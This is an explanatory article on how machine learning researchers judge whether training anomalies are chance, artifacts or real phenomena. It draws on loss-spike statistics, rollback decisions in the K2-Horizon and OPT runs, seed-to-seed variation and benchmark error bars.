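# How machine learning researchers decide whether an anomaly in training is noise or a real phenomenon

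## Training curves, noise, artifacts and real phenomena

An *anomaly* in neural network training is an observation that researchers did not expect and cannot yet explain. For example, the loss (a measure of the network's prediction error) may jump, an ability may appear abruptly, or a few internal values may grow thousands of times larger than their neighbours. Some anomalies turn out to be chance, others come from faulty equipment or the measurement method, and a few are previously unnoticed properties of neural networks.

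*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. It reports that the loss of the largest model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555 of training. Several possible causes can look the same on a chart of the loss. The text at that point may have contained something odd, a processor may have returned a wrong number, the code may have mishandled a rare case, or low-precision arithmetic may have rounded away a small quantity. The network may also have reached a state in which an ordinary training update did great damage.

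### What happens in a training step

A network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts; the largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion of them. A training step begins with a *batch* of examples. In that run a batch was 4,096 sequences of 8,192 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), about 33.6 million tokens in all. The network passes the tokens through its layers, and the intermediate values that it computes on the way are its *activations*. At the end it produces one raw score, a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The *softmax* function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

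p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The usual loss for one position in the text is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss on the chart is the average of these losses over the batch.

If the K2 Team's numbers refer to this usual loss, a loss of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.41 for the right token, and a loss of 18 to about one in 66 million. A model that guessed evenly among the 250,624 tokens of the vocabulary would have a loss of only 12.4. At the top of the jump, the model did worse than that, so it must have strongly favored wrong tokens.

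After computing the loss, the computer works out the *gradient*: for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The *gradient norm* is the overall size of this correction, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the simplest learning rule, each weight moves against its gradient by an amount that the *learning rate* η sets:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient

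Engineers usually cap the gradient norm first, so that no single batch can move the weights too far. The K2 Team set the cap at 1.0.

The standard optimizer, Adam, modifies this rule using past gradients. For each weight it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and it moves the weight by η × m/√v, with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Weights with small gradients therefore take steps about as large as weights with big ones. Because the averages carry over from step to step, a single bad gradient can distort updates well after the batch that produced it, which matters when tracing an anomaly. At the K2 Team's setting, the contribution of any one step to v shrinks by 5 per cent with every later step, so about 36 per cent of it remains after twenty.

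### The loss curve, repeats and rounding

The *loss curve* plots the loss at every step. It usually falls steeply at first and slowly later, and it jitters throughout because each batch contains different text, some of it harder to predict. The initial weights and the order of the data are also random. A *seed* fixes these random choices, so a run with a different seed is an independent repeat.

A researcher can train a small network with dozens of different seeds. A second full run is rarely possible for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as the K2 Team's was, so engineers rely instead on *checkpoints*, which are saved copies of the weights and Adam's averages from which training can resume. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps.

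Computers also store all these numbers with limited precision. The FP32 format uses 32 bits and keeps about seven significant decimal digits, while BF16 uses 16 bits and keeps two or three. In BF16 the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so 1 + 0.001 rounds to 1, and an update of that size to a weight near 1 would be lost. The K2 Team, like many others, ran the network's layers in BF16 and kept the master copy of the weights in FP32. Rounding also makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of its terms. Parallel processors do not always add in the same order, so a repeat run with the same seed can drift away from the original.

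A training run is unusually easy to inspect. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers know the exact equations of the process and can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss. In their view, training is hard to understand because these parts interact in complex ways.

### The possible verdicts

An investigation can end in any of six verdicts. What separates them in practice is the change that makes the effect go away.

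| Verdict | Example | What removes the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation | A batch happens to contain hard text, and the loss rises for one step | Averaging over more batches or seeds |
| Fault of hardware or software | A damaged processor returns a wrong product and raises no error message | Another machine, or corrected code |
| Rounding effect | A weight in BF16 stays at 1 because every update is smaller than the gap to the next number | A format with more bits |
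| Product of the measurement | A test credits only wholly correct sums, so steady progress on single digits looks like a sudden jump | A different metric |
| Real phenomenon | A network fits its training examples perfectly and only much later does well on unseen ones (*grokking*) | None of the changes above |
| Real but unimportant phenomenon | One garbled document raises the loss whenever it comes up, with no lasting effect on the model | None of the changes above, and little reason to look for one |

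Faults, rounding effects and products of the measurement are all *artifacts*, because they come from the equipment, the arithmetic, the set-up or the test rather than the thing under study. An anomaly can involve both an artifact and a real phenomenon. For example, if activations really do grow during training until a number format can no longer hold them, the failure is a rounding effect, but the growth is real. A researcher who stops after finding the rounding effect will miss the growth.

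### Data and phenomena

The philosophers Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, distinguished *data*, the records an experiment produces, from *phenomena*, the stable features of the world for which those records are evidence. A loss of 18 at one step of one run is data, but not yet a phenomenon that a theory of neural networks should explain.

Their simplest example is the melting point of lead. Repeated measurements with the same thermometer and sample give slightly different readings, because each reading depends not only on the melting point but also on the purity of the sample, the workings of the thermometer and how quickly the observer reacted. If these small disturbances are independent, similar in size, additive and as likely to raise a reading as to lower it, the readings will follow a roughly normal distribution. Their mean will then be a good estimate of the melting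 point, even if no single reading matches it. A theory of metals should explain why lead melts at about 327 °C, but it isn't expected to explain why a particular reading was slightly high.

Bogen and Woodward argue that data are specific to a particular apparatus, while a phenomenon has "stable, repeatable characteristics" that different procedures can detect. They see reason to suspect an artifact when an effect appears in only one specialised body of data or changes greatly with the details of the procedure.

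Bogen and Woodward's main case shows how much work it can take to test such a suspicion. In 1973 physicists at the European laboratory CERN were looking for weak neutral currents, interactions in which a neutrino strikes a particle in an atomic nucleus and remains a neutrino. Of about 290,000 photographs, roughly 100 showed the expected pattern, a burst of tracks without the long straight track of a muon. Stray neutrons could produce the same pattern, and the physicists could not calculate from theory how many neutrons there were, so they used several rough simulations to put an upper bound on the number. They also noticed that the candidates were spread throughout the detector, whereas neutrons should have struck mostly near its walls. An American experiment that used electronic detectors, and so produced quite different data, also found the effect. None of this explained any single photograph,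 and Bogen and Woodward conclude more generally that one can establish that data are reliable without explaining them.

The K2 Team trained four models of very different sizes on the same text and divided each loss curve by its final loss. The four curves nearly coincided. Each curve is data, and their common shape is a candidate phenomenon. The division forces the curves to meet at the end but, as the team notes, not to agree earlier. An earlier finding by another group, Bergsma and colleagues, strengthens the case that the common shape is real.

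Norelli, Votsis and Williamson, in *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning*, accept the distinction between data and phenomena but reject the claim that theories do not predict data. They argue that a network trained on lung scans makes predictions that doctors can check directly against new scans. Their objection concerns machine learning as a tool of other sciences and does not affect the checks for artifacts. They also report a complaint by the philosopher Bruce Glymour that "data and phenomena" merely renames the statistician's sample and population. That seems right for chance variation, since the seeds a researcher tries are a sample of all the runs that might have happened, but it does not cover artifacts. If a test itself produces a jump, it will do so with every seed, so a larger sample will only make the mistake look more convincing.

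Bogen and Woodward thought that individual data points, such as those in the lead experiment, mostly can't be explained systematically, because too many passing causes combine in each. In training, an engineer with a checkpoint and complete records can often explain a single data point, and has a reason to try, because they have to choose where to resume the run.

### Artifacts with lawful causes

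Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that an artifact can still be real, using a puzzle from image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, and a network will then label it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Researchers first explained this as noise, meaning that the network had picked up accidents of its training images. Ilyas and colleagues then trained networks only on images altered in this way, and the networks did well on ordinary photographs. When the same group removed the patterns responsible from the training images, networks became harder to fool but also less accurate. The patterns therefore carried information and were not noise.

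Buckner argues that the networks' patterns might still not belong to the animals. A lens flare in a photograph reliably indicates where the light source was, but it was not in the scene, because the lens produced it. The Gibbs phenomenon in signal processing is similar. When an engineer approximates a signal with an abrupt step by adding up a finite number of smooth waves, the sum overshoots beside the step, however many waves are used. The overshoot is a good guide to the step's location but not its height. Buckner leaves open which of the networks' patterns are artifacts in this sense.

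The answer also depends on what the researcher wants to know. WashU's *One researcher's artifact is another's result* describes an account of artifacts by the philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen that considers both a stray cause and the purpose of the investigation. For example, kidney stones produce sparkles on an ultrasound image. An anatomist has to disregard the sparkles, which are not in the kidney, while a physician looking for stones wants to see them.

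Rounding effects in training, for example, result systematically from the number format, can recur whenever the same conditions do, and can stop a network from learning. Someone studying learning will want to remove them, while someone designing number formats will want to study them. Calling an effect an artifact therefore identifies its source relative to a particular claim, but doesn't establish whether it is repeatable or whether it matters.

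Buckner suggests two tests, triangulation and intervention. Triangulation means using several different methods to see whether the same pattern returns, though Buckner concedes that researchers who don't know which settings produce an artifact won't know which ones to vary. Intervention means changing one thing to see whether another changes too, since a signal can predict something without affecting it. Buckner recalls that cycling through a certain German forest on sunny days reliably brought on a visual migraine. The migraine perfectly predicted the forest, but treating it would not have changed the forest.

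### Two ways of being wrong

A researcher can mistake a real phenomenon for noise or an artifact, or mistake noise or an artifact for a real phenomenon. Which mistake does more harm depends on who is making the decision. An engineer in the middle of a run loses little by being too cautious. The K2 Team lost at most about 250 steps, or 8.4 billion tokens out of 15 trillion, by returning to the latest checkpoint, whereas continuing through a real instability might spoil the rest of the run.

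In published research, an artifact mistaken for a discovery sends other groups after it and may shape the design of later models. Bogen and Woodward put the burden of proof on the person who makes the claim. In their example, critics of telepathy experiments need not show what went wrong, only that the experimenters have not ruled out chance, unconscious cues or fraud. This rule is a sound defence against false discoveries, but used alone it makes dismissal too easy, because almost nobody has ruled out every fault when an anomaly is new. Other researchers will test a false discovery with different seeds and metrics, but nobody has a reason to revisit a wrongly dismissed anomaly once the run resumes and the curve looks normal. A real phenomenon should recur and give researchers another chance to notice it, though perhaps in a model that people already use.

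Researchers run these checks roughly in order of increasing effort. They first measure how far the observation falls outside the usual variation. For a loss spike, they then replay that stretch of training from a checkpoint to see whether the spike recurs. Next they check the hardware, code and set-up, then the arithmetic, which they can test by repeating the run at higher numerical precision, and then the metric. If the effect remains, they look for an explanation inside the network, either by tracking what it learns before a sudden improvement appears or by removing one component at a time to see what depends on it. For surprising behaviour after a further round of training, they need a control run that is identical except for the suspected cause.

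## Measuring how unusual an observation is

How unusual an observation is depends on how much the quantity normally varies. To judge a jump in the loss, a researcher can compare that step with recent steps of the same run. To judge a surprising final score, it is better to compare the run with others that differ only in their random seed.

### A baseline within one run

The K2 Team set out a measure for loss spikes in *K2-V2* (2025), its report on an earlier language model with 70 billion weights, and used it again in *K2-Horizon*. It is a form of *z-score*, which expresses how far a value lies from a typical value in units of the usual spread. For each step t, the team takes a window of recent steps covering about 1 per cent of the whole run, or some 12,500 steps for K2-V2. With y_t as the loss at step t, it computes:

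m_t = median of the losses in the window

MAD_t = median of |y_s − m_s| over the steps s in the window

z_t = (y_t − m_t) / (1.4826 × MAD_t)

MAD is the *median absolute deviation*, the median distance between the losses in the window and their local medians. If the noise is normally distributed, the MAD is about 0.6745 standard deviations, so multiplying it by 1.4826 (1/0.6745) gives an estimate of the standard deviation. The formula compares each earlier loss with the median at its own step, m_s, so the steady fall of the loss during training does not count as variation.

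*K2-Horizon* flags a step as a spike if z exceeds 5. Since the loss may fluctuate as it comes back down, the paper counts episodes instead of single steps. An episode begins at the first step above 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

At one step in the training of the largest K2-Horizon model, the loss reached 1.07 when the local median was 0.89. The K2 Team estimated this rise at about 15 typical fluctuations, so one fluctuation was (1.07 − 0.89)/15, or about 0.012. The flagging threshold of 5 fluctuations corresponded to a loss of about 0.95. The spike lasted a single step, and training continued unaffected.

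The team uses the median and MAD because spikes distort the mean and standard deviation. Suppose a window of 2,000 steps includes 100 steps from an earlier spike with a loss of 3, while the rest vary around 0.89 as in the example. The mean rises to about 1.00 and the standard deviation to about 0.46, so a new loss of 1.07 would be less than a fifth of a standard deviation above the mean, too little to stand out. The median hardly moves, the MAD grows by about 6 per cent, and the new loss still scores about 14. The team also scores stretches of training that it later discarded against the median and MAD of the run it kept, so that a failing stretch isn't compared only with itself.

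The score misses slow changes. If the loss drifts upward over many thousands of steps, the median drifts with it and no single step stands out. A fixed threshold would catch such a drift, but it fails when the normal level changes. The automatic monitor for the largest K2-Horizon model used fixed loss thresholds, including one at 0.97, well above the average loss of 0.88 near the end of the first phase of training. The team then changed the mix of training text. The loss averaged 1.10 over the next 100 steps and was still 0.98 at the end of the second phase, so the normal loss would have been above the old threshold. The K2 Team notes that engineers have to retune such thresholds whenever the range of the loss shifts.

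### The problem of many looks

How much a score of 5 means depends on how many readings a researcher has looked at. If fluctuations were independent and normally distributed, a single reading would have a probability of about 0.00135 of exceeding 3 and about 0.00000029 of exceeding 5. The largest K2-Horizon model trained for 450,000 steps. With one reading per step, a threshold of 3 would produce about 600 false alarms in a run of that length, while a threshold of 5 would produce about one false alarm every eight runs.

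Engineers also watch many quantities besides the loss. With 100 independent quantities, the same calculation gives about 13 readings above 5. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of readings. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent, the threshold has to be about 5.2 for 450,000 readings of one quantity, and about 6.0 for that many readings of each of 100 quantities.

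These figures are only a guide, because real loss noise is neither independent nor normal. The weights and Adam's running averages carry over from step to step, so high readings tend to cluster. Large deviations are also far more common than the normal curve predicts. The K2 Team counted 154 spike episodes on the path to the final model, where independent normal noise would probably have produced none. In the first phase, the median episode peaked at a score of about 17 and the largest at about 950. The example's spike, at 15, was far outside ordinary step-to-step variation but slightly smaller than a typical spike of that phase. The run's earlier spikes are therefore a better reference than the normal curve for judging whether a new spike is worse than usual.

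### Variation between runs

Very small differences between two training runs can lead to different results. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), changing one random bit in the initial weights was enough to make the trained networks differ. Researchers therefore have to repeat a run several times to learn how much its outcome varies by chance.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine language model training runs to an existing one at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run used a different seed, which changed both the initial weights and the make-up of the batches. The researchers compared the ten final scores at each size on four tests and called a run an outlier if it lay more than two standard deviations from the mean. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, both of the largest size, and they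 were the only two with loss spikes.

The two-standard-deviation rule is weak evidence by itself. Among 200 scores, a few should cross the threshold by chance. A stricter rule would not help much, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. Among ten values, none can lie more than about 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so a threshold of 3 could never flag anything. The loss spikes and the weights make the case for these two outliers much stronger. Van der Wal and colleagues sorted every checkpoint into one of five states based on statistics of its weights. Stable runs passed through the states in order, but the two outliers fell back to earlier states and left the usual path long before their scores dropped. The method needed about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably, which is too late to save much computing.

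Models with different seeds also answered many individual questions differently, even though their average scores were similar. Their agreement was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A model's failure on one particular question may be due more to its seed than to the training method.

The amount of ordinary variation also changes during training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-token probabilities differed between models trained with different seeds. After an early phase of nearly uniform predictions, the models converged sharply and then diverged sharply. A slow second convergence followed, which was faster in larger models and never happened in the smaller ones. A baseline from the end of training, or from a small model, may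 therefore be wrong for the middle of a large model's training run.

Networks trained with different random seeds may be equally good even when their test scores clearly differ. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 10,000 test images. After 64 passes through the training data, the average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The runs in the top quarter on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other.

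Jordan explains this with a simple model. Suppose that over many seeds the network gets image i wrong with probability ε_i, and that a mistake on one image makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. The variance of the error rate on n images is then:

(1/n²) × Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost all of the 0.149 that Jordan observed. Variances add, so the remainder is about √(0.149² − 0.145²), or 0.034 points, close to Jordan's more exact estimate of 0.033. The remainder is how much the seeds would differ on an unlimited supply of similar images, and it is less than a quarter of the observed spread. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) repeated the comparison with 10,000 runs of a much faster training method. In every setting, the test-set variance was at least five times the variance in true accuracy.

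The result holds only for networks that have trained long enough. After four passes through the data, most of the variation in Jordan's runs was real (0.52 points out of 0.56). The same was true when Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large (trained it further on a narrow task) 1,000 times. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, of which Jordan attributed 2.08 to real differences. For the smaller BERT-Base, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. Real differences also grew when the test images were unlike the training images, such as sketches instead of photographs.

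Fine-tuning results can vary more than the usual error bar suggests. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that compared training recipes using one run of each. When the researchers repeated a recipe and changed only the seed, the variation between runs was about twice the error they had expected from the limited number of test questions. They concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their method to detect. Running more seeds also shows how the results are distributed. If they fall into two separate clusters, a mean and standard deviation can mislead.

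### Error bars on benchmark scores

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For example, if model A answers 70 per cent of 500 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2.0 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 66 to 74 per cent.

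Suppose model B scores 74 per cent. If the models answered different sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, about 2.8 points. The 4-point gap is then 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

If both models answered the same questions, a researcher can compare them question by question. Suppose only B was right on 61 questions, only A on 41, and the models were both right or both wrong on the rest. The variance of the difference per question is 102/500 − 0.04², or about 0.202, which gives a standard error of √(0.202/500), about 2.0 points. The gap is now 2.0 standard errors, just past the conventional limit of 1.96. Pairing helps because the models tend to get the same questions wrong. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on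 many tests the paired error of a difference is about as large as the error of a single score.

A test of 500 questions could still easily miss a real gap of 4 points. By Miller's formula, a test would need (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.202/0.04², or about 990 questions, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The number of questions can also be misleading in reading tests, where many questions may concern the same passage and a model that misunderstands it will get several wrong at once. When Miller allowed for this on the reading test DROP, the standard error was three times as large.

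Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. Wang calls this *prediction noise* and distinguishes it from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. A chart of test scores during training uses the same questions at every checkpoint, so it shows only prediction noise. One curve can therefore stay above another for a whole run but fall below it on a different, equally good set of questions.

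Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software repair tasks. The runs differed by 1.7 standard errors with one attempt per task, and by 3.5 after averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints. Averaging helped this much because prediction noise was about six times the data noise. Miller also recommends averaging, but warns against making a model's answers less random just to reduce noise. Doing so changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between questions.

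### When only one large run is affordable

Nobody can train a frontier model ten times to get an error bar, so Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested whether the last checkpoints of one run could replace repeated runs. They trained twenty models of a billion weights each, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Across benchmarks, the fluctuation over a run's last checkpoints correlated closely with the variation between initial weights (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86), where an R² of 1 would be a perfect linear relation. These fluctuations can be considerable, as on the science test ARC Challenge, where one model's accuracy ranged over 1.7 points within its last 30 checkpoints. Five checkpoints were enough for a rough estimate of the noise on nearly every benchmark, and twenty usually gave an estimate accurate to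 within 20 per cent on 34 of the 39 benchmarks.

The correlation between checkpoint variation and seed variation shows which benchmarks are noisy, but not that the two vary by the same amount. A researcher would still need a few small repeat runs to estimate one from the other. A long test can also be noisy. Heineman and colleagues found that 300 questions from ARC Easy gave steadier scores than a machine-written test of about 30,000 questions.

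Repeating small training runs also has limits. Van der Wal and colleagues found no outliers among their forty runs at the four smaller sizes, but two of their ten runs at the largest size went wrong. A team that had tested its method only at the smaller sizes would have had no warning of this.

A second model trained on the same batches provides another baseline. The K2 Team gave its models of 3.7 and 36 billion weights identical batches at every step, and did the same for its models of 7 and 32 billion. If the loss rises at the same step in both models of a pair, the text in that batch is a likely cause. If it rises in only one, the batch is unlikely to be the cause simply because it was unusually hard.

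Researchers can also reserve their few repeat runs for the most important comparison. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examines whether language models benefit from a first round of training on artificial data. It relies mostly on single runs but uses three seeds for the 3-billion-weight model, on which its conclusions depend most. Across these seeds, the effect kept the same direction in every category of practical tasks, but on a grammar test it ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a single seed could have suggested either that the artificial data hurt or that it helped.

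A researcher can at least repeat a run with the same seed. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) reports eight such repeats for two new optimizers, in which the loss changed by up to 0.0029, so any claimed improvement of that size or less would need more evidence. One repeat per setting may still underestimate the noise, and it doesn't show much about how a different seed would change the result.

### Clear statistics with the wrong explanation

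A high score makes ordinary variation an unlikely explanation, but does not rule out an artifact. Some of Jordan's image classifiers reached 95 per cent accuracy, which is 3.9 standard deviations above the average. Normally distributed noise would produce about three such networks in 60,000 runs, so anyone who searches long enough will find one. Such a network's advantage is repeatable, since it will get the same accuracy on the same 10,000 test images every time. However, Jordan's results suggest that it would do about as well as the others on new images, because its advantage is specific to that test set.

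Adding test questions does not help if the grading is wrong. If a grading program rejects numbers written with commas, and only one of two models writes them that way, a longer test will narrow the error bar around the wrong figure. Similarly, a high z-score does not identify the cause of a loss spike, so engineers next replay that part of training.

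## Loss spikes: replaying the run, finding the trigger and deciding whether to roll back

When the loss jumps during a large run, engineers can let training continue, restart from the latest checkpoint, roll back to an earlier one, or stop and look for the cause. They usually have to choose before they know what happened. Going back wastes computing time if the loss would have recovered by itself. But if it would not have, continuing wastes every further step and may leave the model permanently worse.

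### When to intervene

For *K2-V2*, the K2 Team based this decision on how long a spike lasted as well as how high it went. Narrow spikes often corrected themselves, whereas wide ones sometimes hurt the model's scores on practical tasks. The team's monitor looked at a window of recent steps and restarted the run only if two conditions held:

lowest loss in the window > T_min

highest loss in the window > T_max

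The condition on the lowest loss rules out spikes during which the loss returned to normal, even for one step, and the one on the highest loss rules out stretches in which the loss was slightly raised but steady.

*K2-Horizon* gives the loss thresholds used for its largest model. Every 30 minutes, a program checked the last 35 minutes of training. It restarted the run if the loss had stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and had exceeded 1.2 at least once. A looser rule (five steps above 0.95, at least one of them above 0.99) only sent the engineers a message. A nine-step spike to a loss of 5 would therefore have produced a message but no restart. Restarted runs resumed from the last checkpoint before the spike began. Checkpoints were saved every 250 steps, so a spike at step 199,555 would send the run back to step 199,500.

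A rule based on width can't be applied until the spike has lasted a while, and width is only a rough guide to harm. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, sort the spikes they saw in language models into neutral, benign, malignant and catastrophic, but they consider telling these apart precisely an open problem. A model can also get worse without any spike. During a later stage of training, the K2-Horizon model with 3.7 billion weights dropped about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and 15 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while its loss looked normal. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested.

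After a spike in the largest model, the K2 Team usually restarted from the latest checkpoint. It rolled back further 40 times, 35 of them after a spike. The table shows how much the runs differed. An episode is a stretch of training that the team's z-score flags as a spike.

| Run (weights) | Steps | Episodes in the final run | Episodes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps |
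|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| Largest model, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| Largest model, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

The longest rollback in the largest model's training discarded 4,217 steps. At 33.6 million tokens per step, that is about 141 billion tokens, or just under 1 per cent of the run. That is about 17 times the most training that a restart could lose.

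The final loss curve makes the largest model's training look much more stable than it was, because it omits the branches that the team discarded. Those branches contained 222 of the 376 episodes. These counts exaggerate the number of separate problems, since an episode counts again whenever a replay reproduces it.

An older record of such decisions is the full day-to-day logbook from the training of OPT-175B, a language model that Meta released in 2022. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the logbook's publication. According to *OPT*, the paper on the model, engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times over two months, and hardware failures caused an estimated 70 or more automatic restarts. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, estimated that the job was running only 52 to 59 per cent of the time.

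When training diverged, the OPT engineers lowered the learning rate and resumed from a checkpoint at which the *loss scalar* was still healthy. The software multiplies the loss by this factor so that small gradients do not round to zero in a 16-bit format, and reduces the factor after a number overflows. In this run, the loss scalar tended to collapse to zero when training diverged. The engineers also lowered the cap on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.3 early in training. They tried a simpler optimizer too, but it did not help. They made these changes one after another in a single run, so their logbook is weak evidence of which ones worked.

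According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents increasingly monitor and troubleshoot the company's research runs. OpenAI reports better results on longer tasks, but people had to intervene in more than half of the successful ones that lasted four to eight hours. The company's success charts also leave out uncertain outcomes, which are common in this kind of work because after a rollback nobody knows whether the run would have recovered without it.

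### What a replay can show

A restart is also an experiment, because it repeats the same stretch of training. The replay starts with the same weights and Adam averages, and it trains on the same text if the software supplies the same batches in the same order. Rounding differences will still make it drift slightly from the original run.

If the spike does not return, it came from something the replay did not reproduce, such as a brief hardware fault or a chance build-up of rounding differences. If it does return, the cause may be the text in the batches, the state of the model (its weights and Adam's averages), or a combination of the two. Engineers can separate these explanations by running the same batches from a different checkpoint, or by keeping the checkpoint and skipping the batches.

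One early loss spike in the largest K2-Horizon model did not recur after the first deep rollback. The loss began to climb at step 84,114, rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The run resumed from step 82,001 and passed through the same steps normally.

The spike near step 199,555, which took the loss to about 18, was much harder to get past. The run resumed from step 199,500 ten times. Six of those attempts reached step 199,538, and five of the six spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542. Engineers then went back to step 196,000. This time the run passed the same point without a spike, and so did four later resumes from step 199,500, presumably using the new checkpoint that the replay had saved there.

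New spikes then appeared near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and later near step 200,520. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past that stretch. If each attempt failed after about 20 steps, forty attempts used about 800 steps, more than the 520 or so that the rollback discarded. The K2 Team had set no limit on returns to the same checkpoint so that repeated failures would alert an engineer to a bad checkpoint.

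The model had probably reached a fragile state by step 199,500, and fairly ordinary text was then enough to cause a spike. A defective batch doesn't explain the pattern well, because if the replay from step 196,000 used the same batches, the text near step 199,540 did not cause a spike in a slightly different model. A random fault would be unlikely to occur within the same five steps in five of six attempts. The weights had little time to drift away from the fragile state in the 40 steps after a restart, but in the 3,500 steps after the rollback, small rounding differences could grow and lead them somewhere else. The later spikes suggest that the new state was only a little safer. One successful rollback doesn't show that going back 3,500 steps was necessary, since a shorter one might have worked too.

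Google's engineers got a similar result in 2022 with the language model PaLM. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the PaLM team trained on the batches from around its spikes, starting from different checkpoints, and saw no spikes. In practice, the team dealt with a spike by going back to an earlier checkpoint and skipping the nearby data. This changes both the text and the state of the model, so its success alone could not show which mattered.

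Chen and colleagues tested skipping data while leaving the model almost as it was. They trained small language models at very high learning rates and skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent level. After each skip, they restored the optimizer to its state one or two steps earlier, but new spikes soon followed.

| Test | State of the model | Batches | Result |
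|---|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon*, restarts from step 199,500 | Nearly the same | Replayed | Spike in five of six attempts |
| *K2-Horizon*, rollback to step 196,000 | Changed | Replayed | No spike there, but others later |
| PaLM, other checkpoints | Changed | Replayed | No spike |
| Chen and colleagues, skipped batches | Nearly the same | Skipped | New spikes soon afterwards |

The same study includes an example of harmless text producing an extreme loss because of the state the model was in. At the peak of one spike, a model with 162 million weights had to predict "ery" after a passage ending in "Command", to make the word "Commandery". It gave the unrelated fragment "ible" a logit of 782, and its loss on the prediction was 610. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma and changed nothing else, the largest logit fell to 95 and the loss to 12.7. Leaving the 0.2 per cent of tokens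 with the highest losses out of training removed the visible spikes, but the model then learned less well overall, so at least some of those tokens must have been useful.

Data alone also can't explain the large differences within the two pairs of K2-Horizon models that trained on identical batches. In one pair, the final runs of the models with 7 and 32 billion weights had 403 and 100 episodes. In the other, those of the models with 3.7 and 36 billion weights had 225 and 30. The text may still affect when a fragile model fails.

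### Whether bad data can make training fail

Sufficiently bad data can still ruin a run. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) added random tokens to clean text and counted how often training diverged. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps, so they ignored spikes from which the model quickly recovered.

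The researchers trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion weights, using 20 seeds for each setting. They varied the share of noise, the set of tokens it came from, and whether they inserted it between the original tokens or replaced some of them with it. On clean text, none of the 20 runs diverged at any model size.

In models with 540 million weights, no run diverged when 30 per cent of the tokens were noise, and every run did at 70 per cent. Repetitive noise was the most harmful. Random sequences of five different tokens caused more failures than sequences drawn from the whole vocabulary of 200,000, although how common those five tokens were in the clean text hardly mattered. Inserting noise into the text was also worse than replacing text with it.

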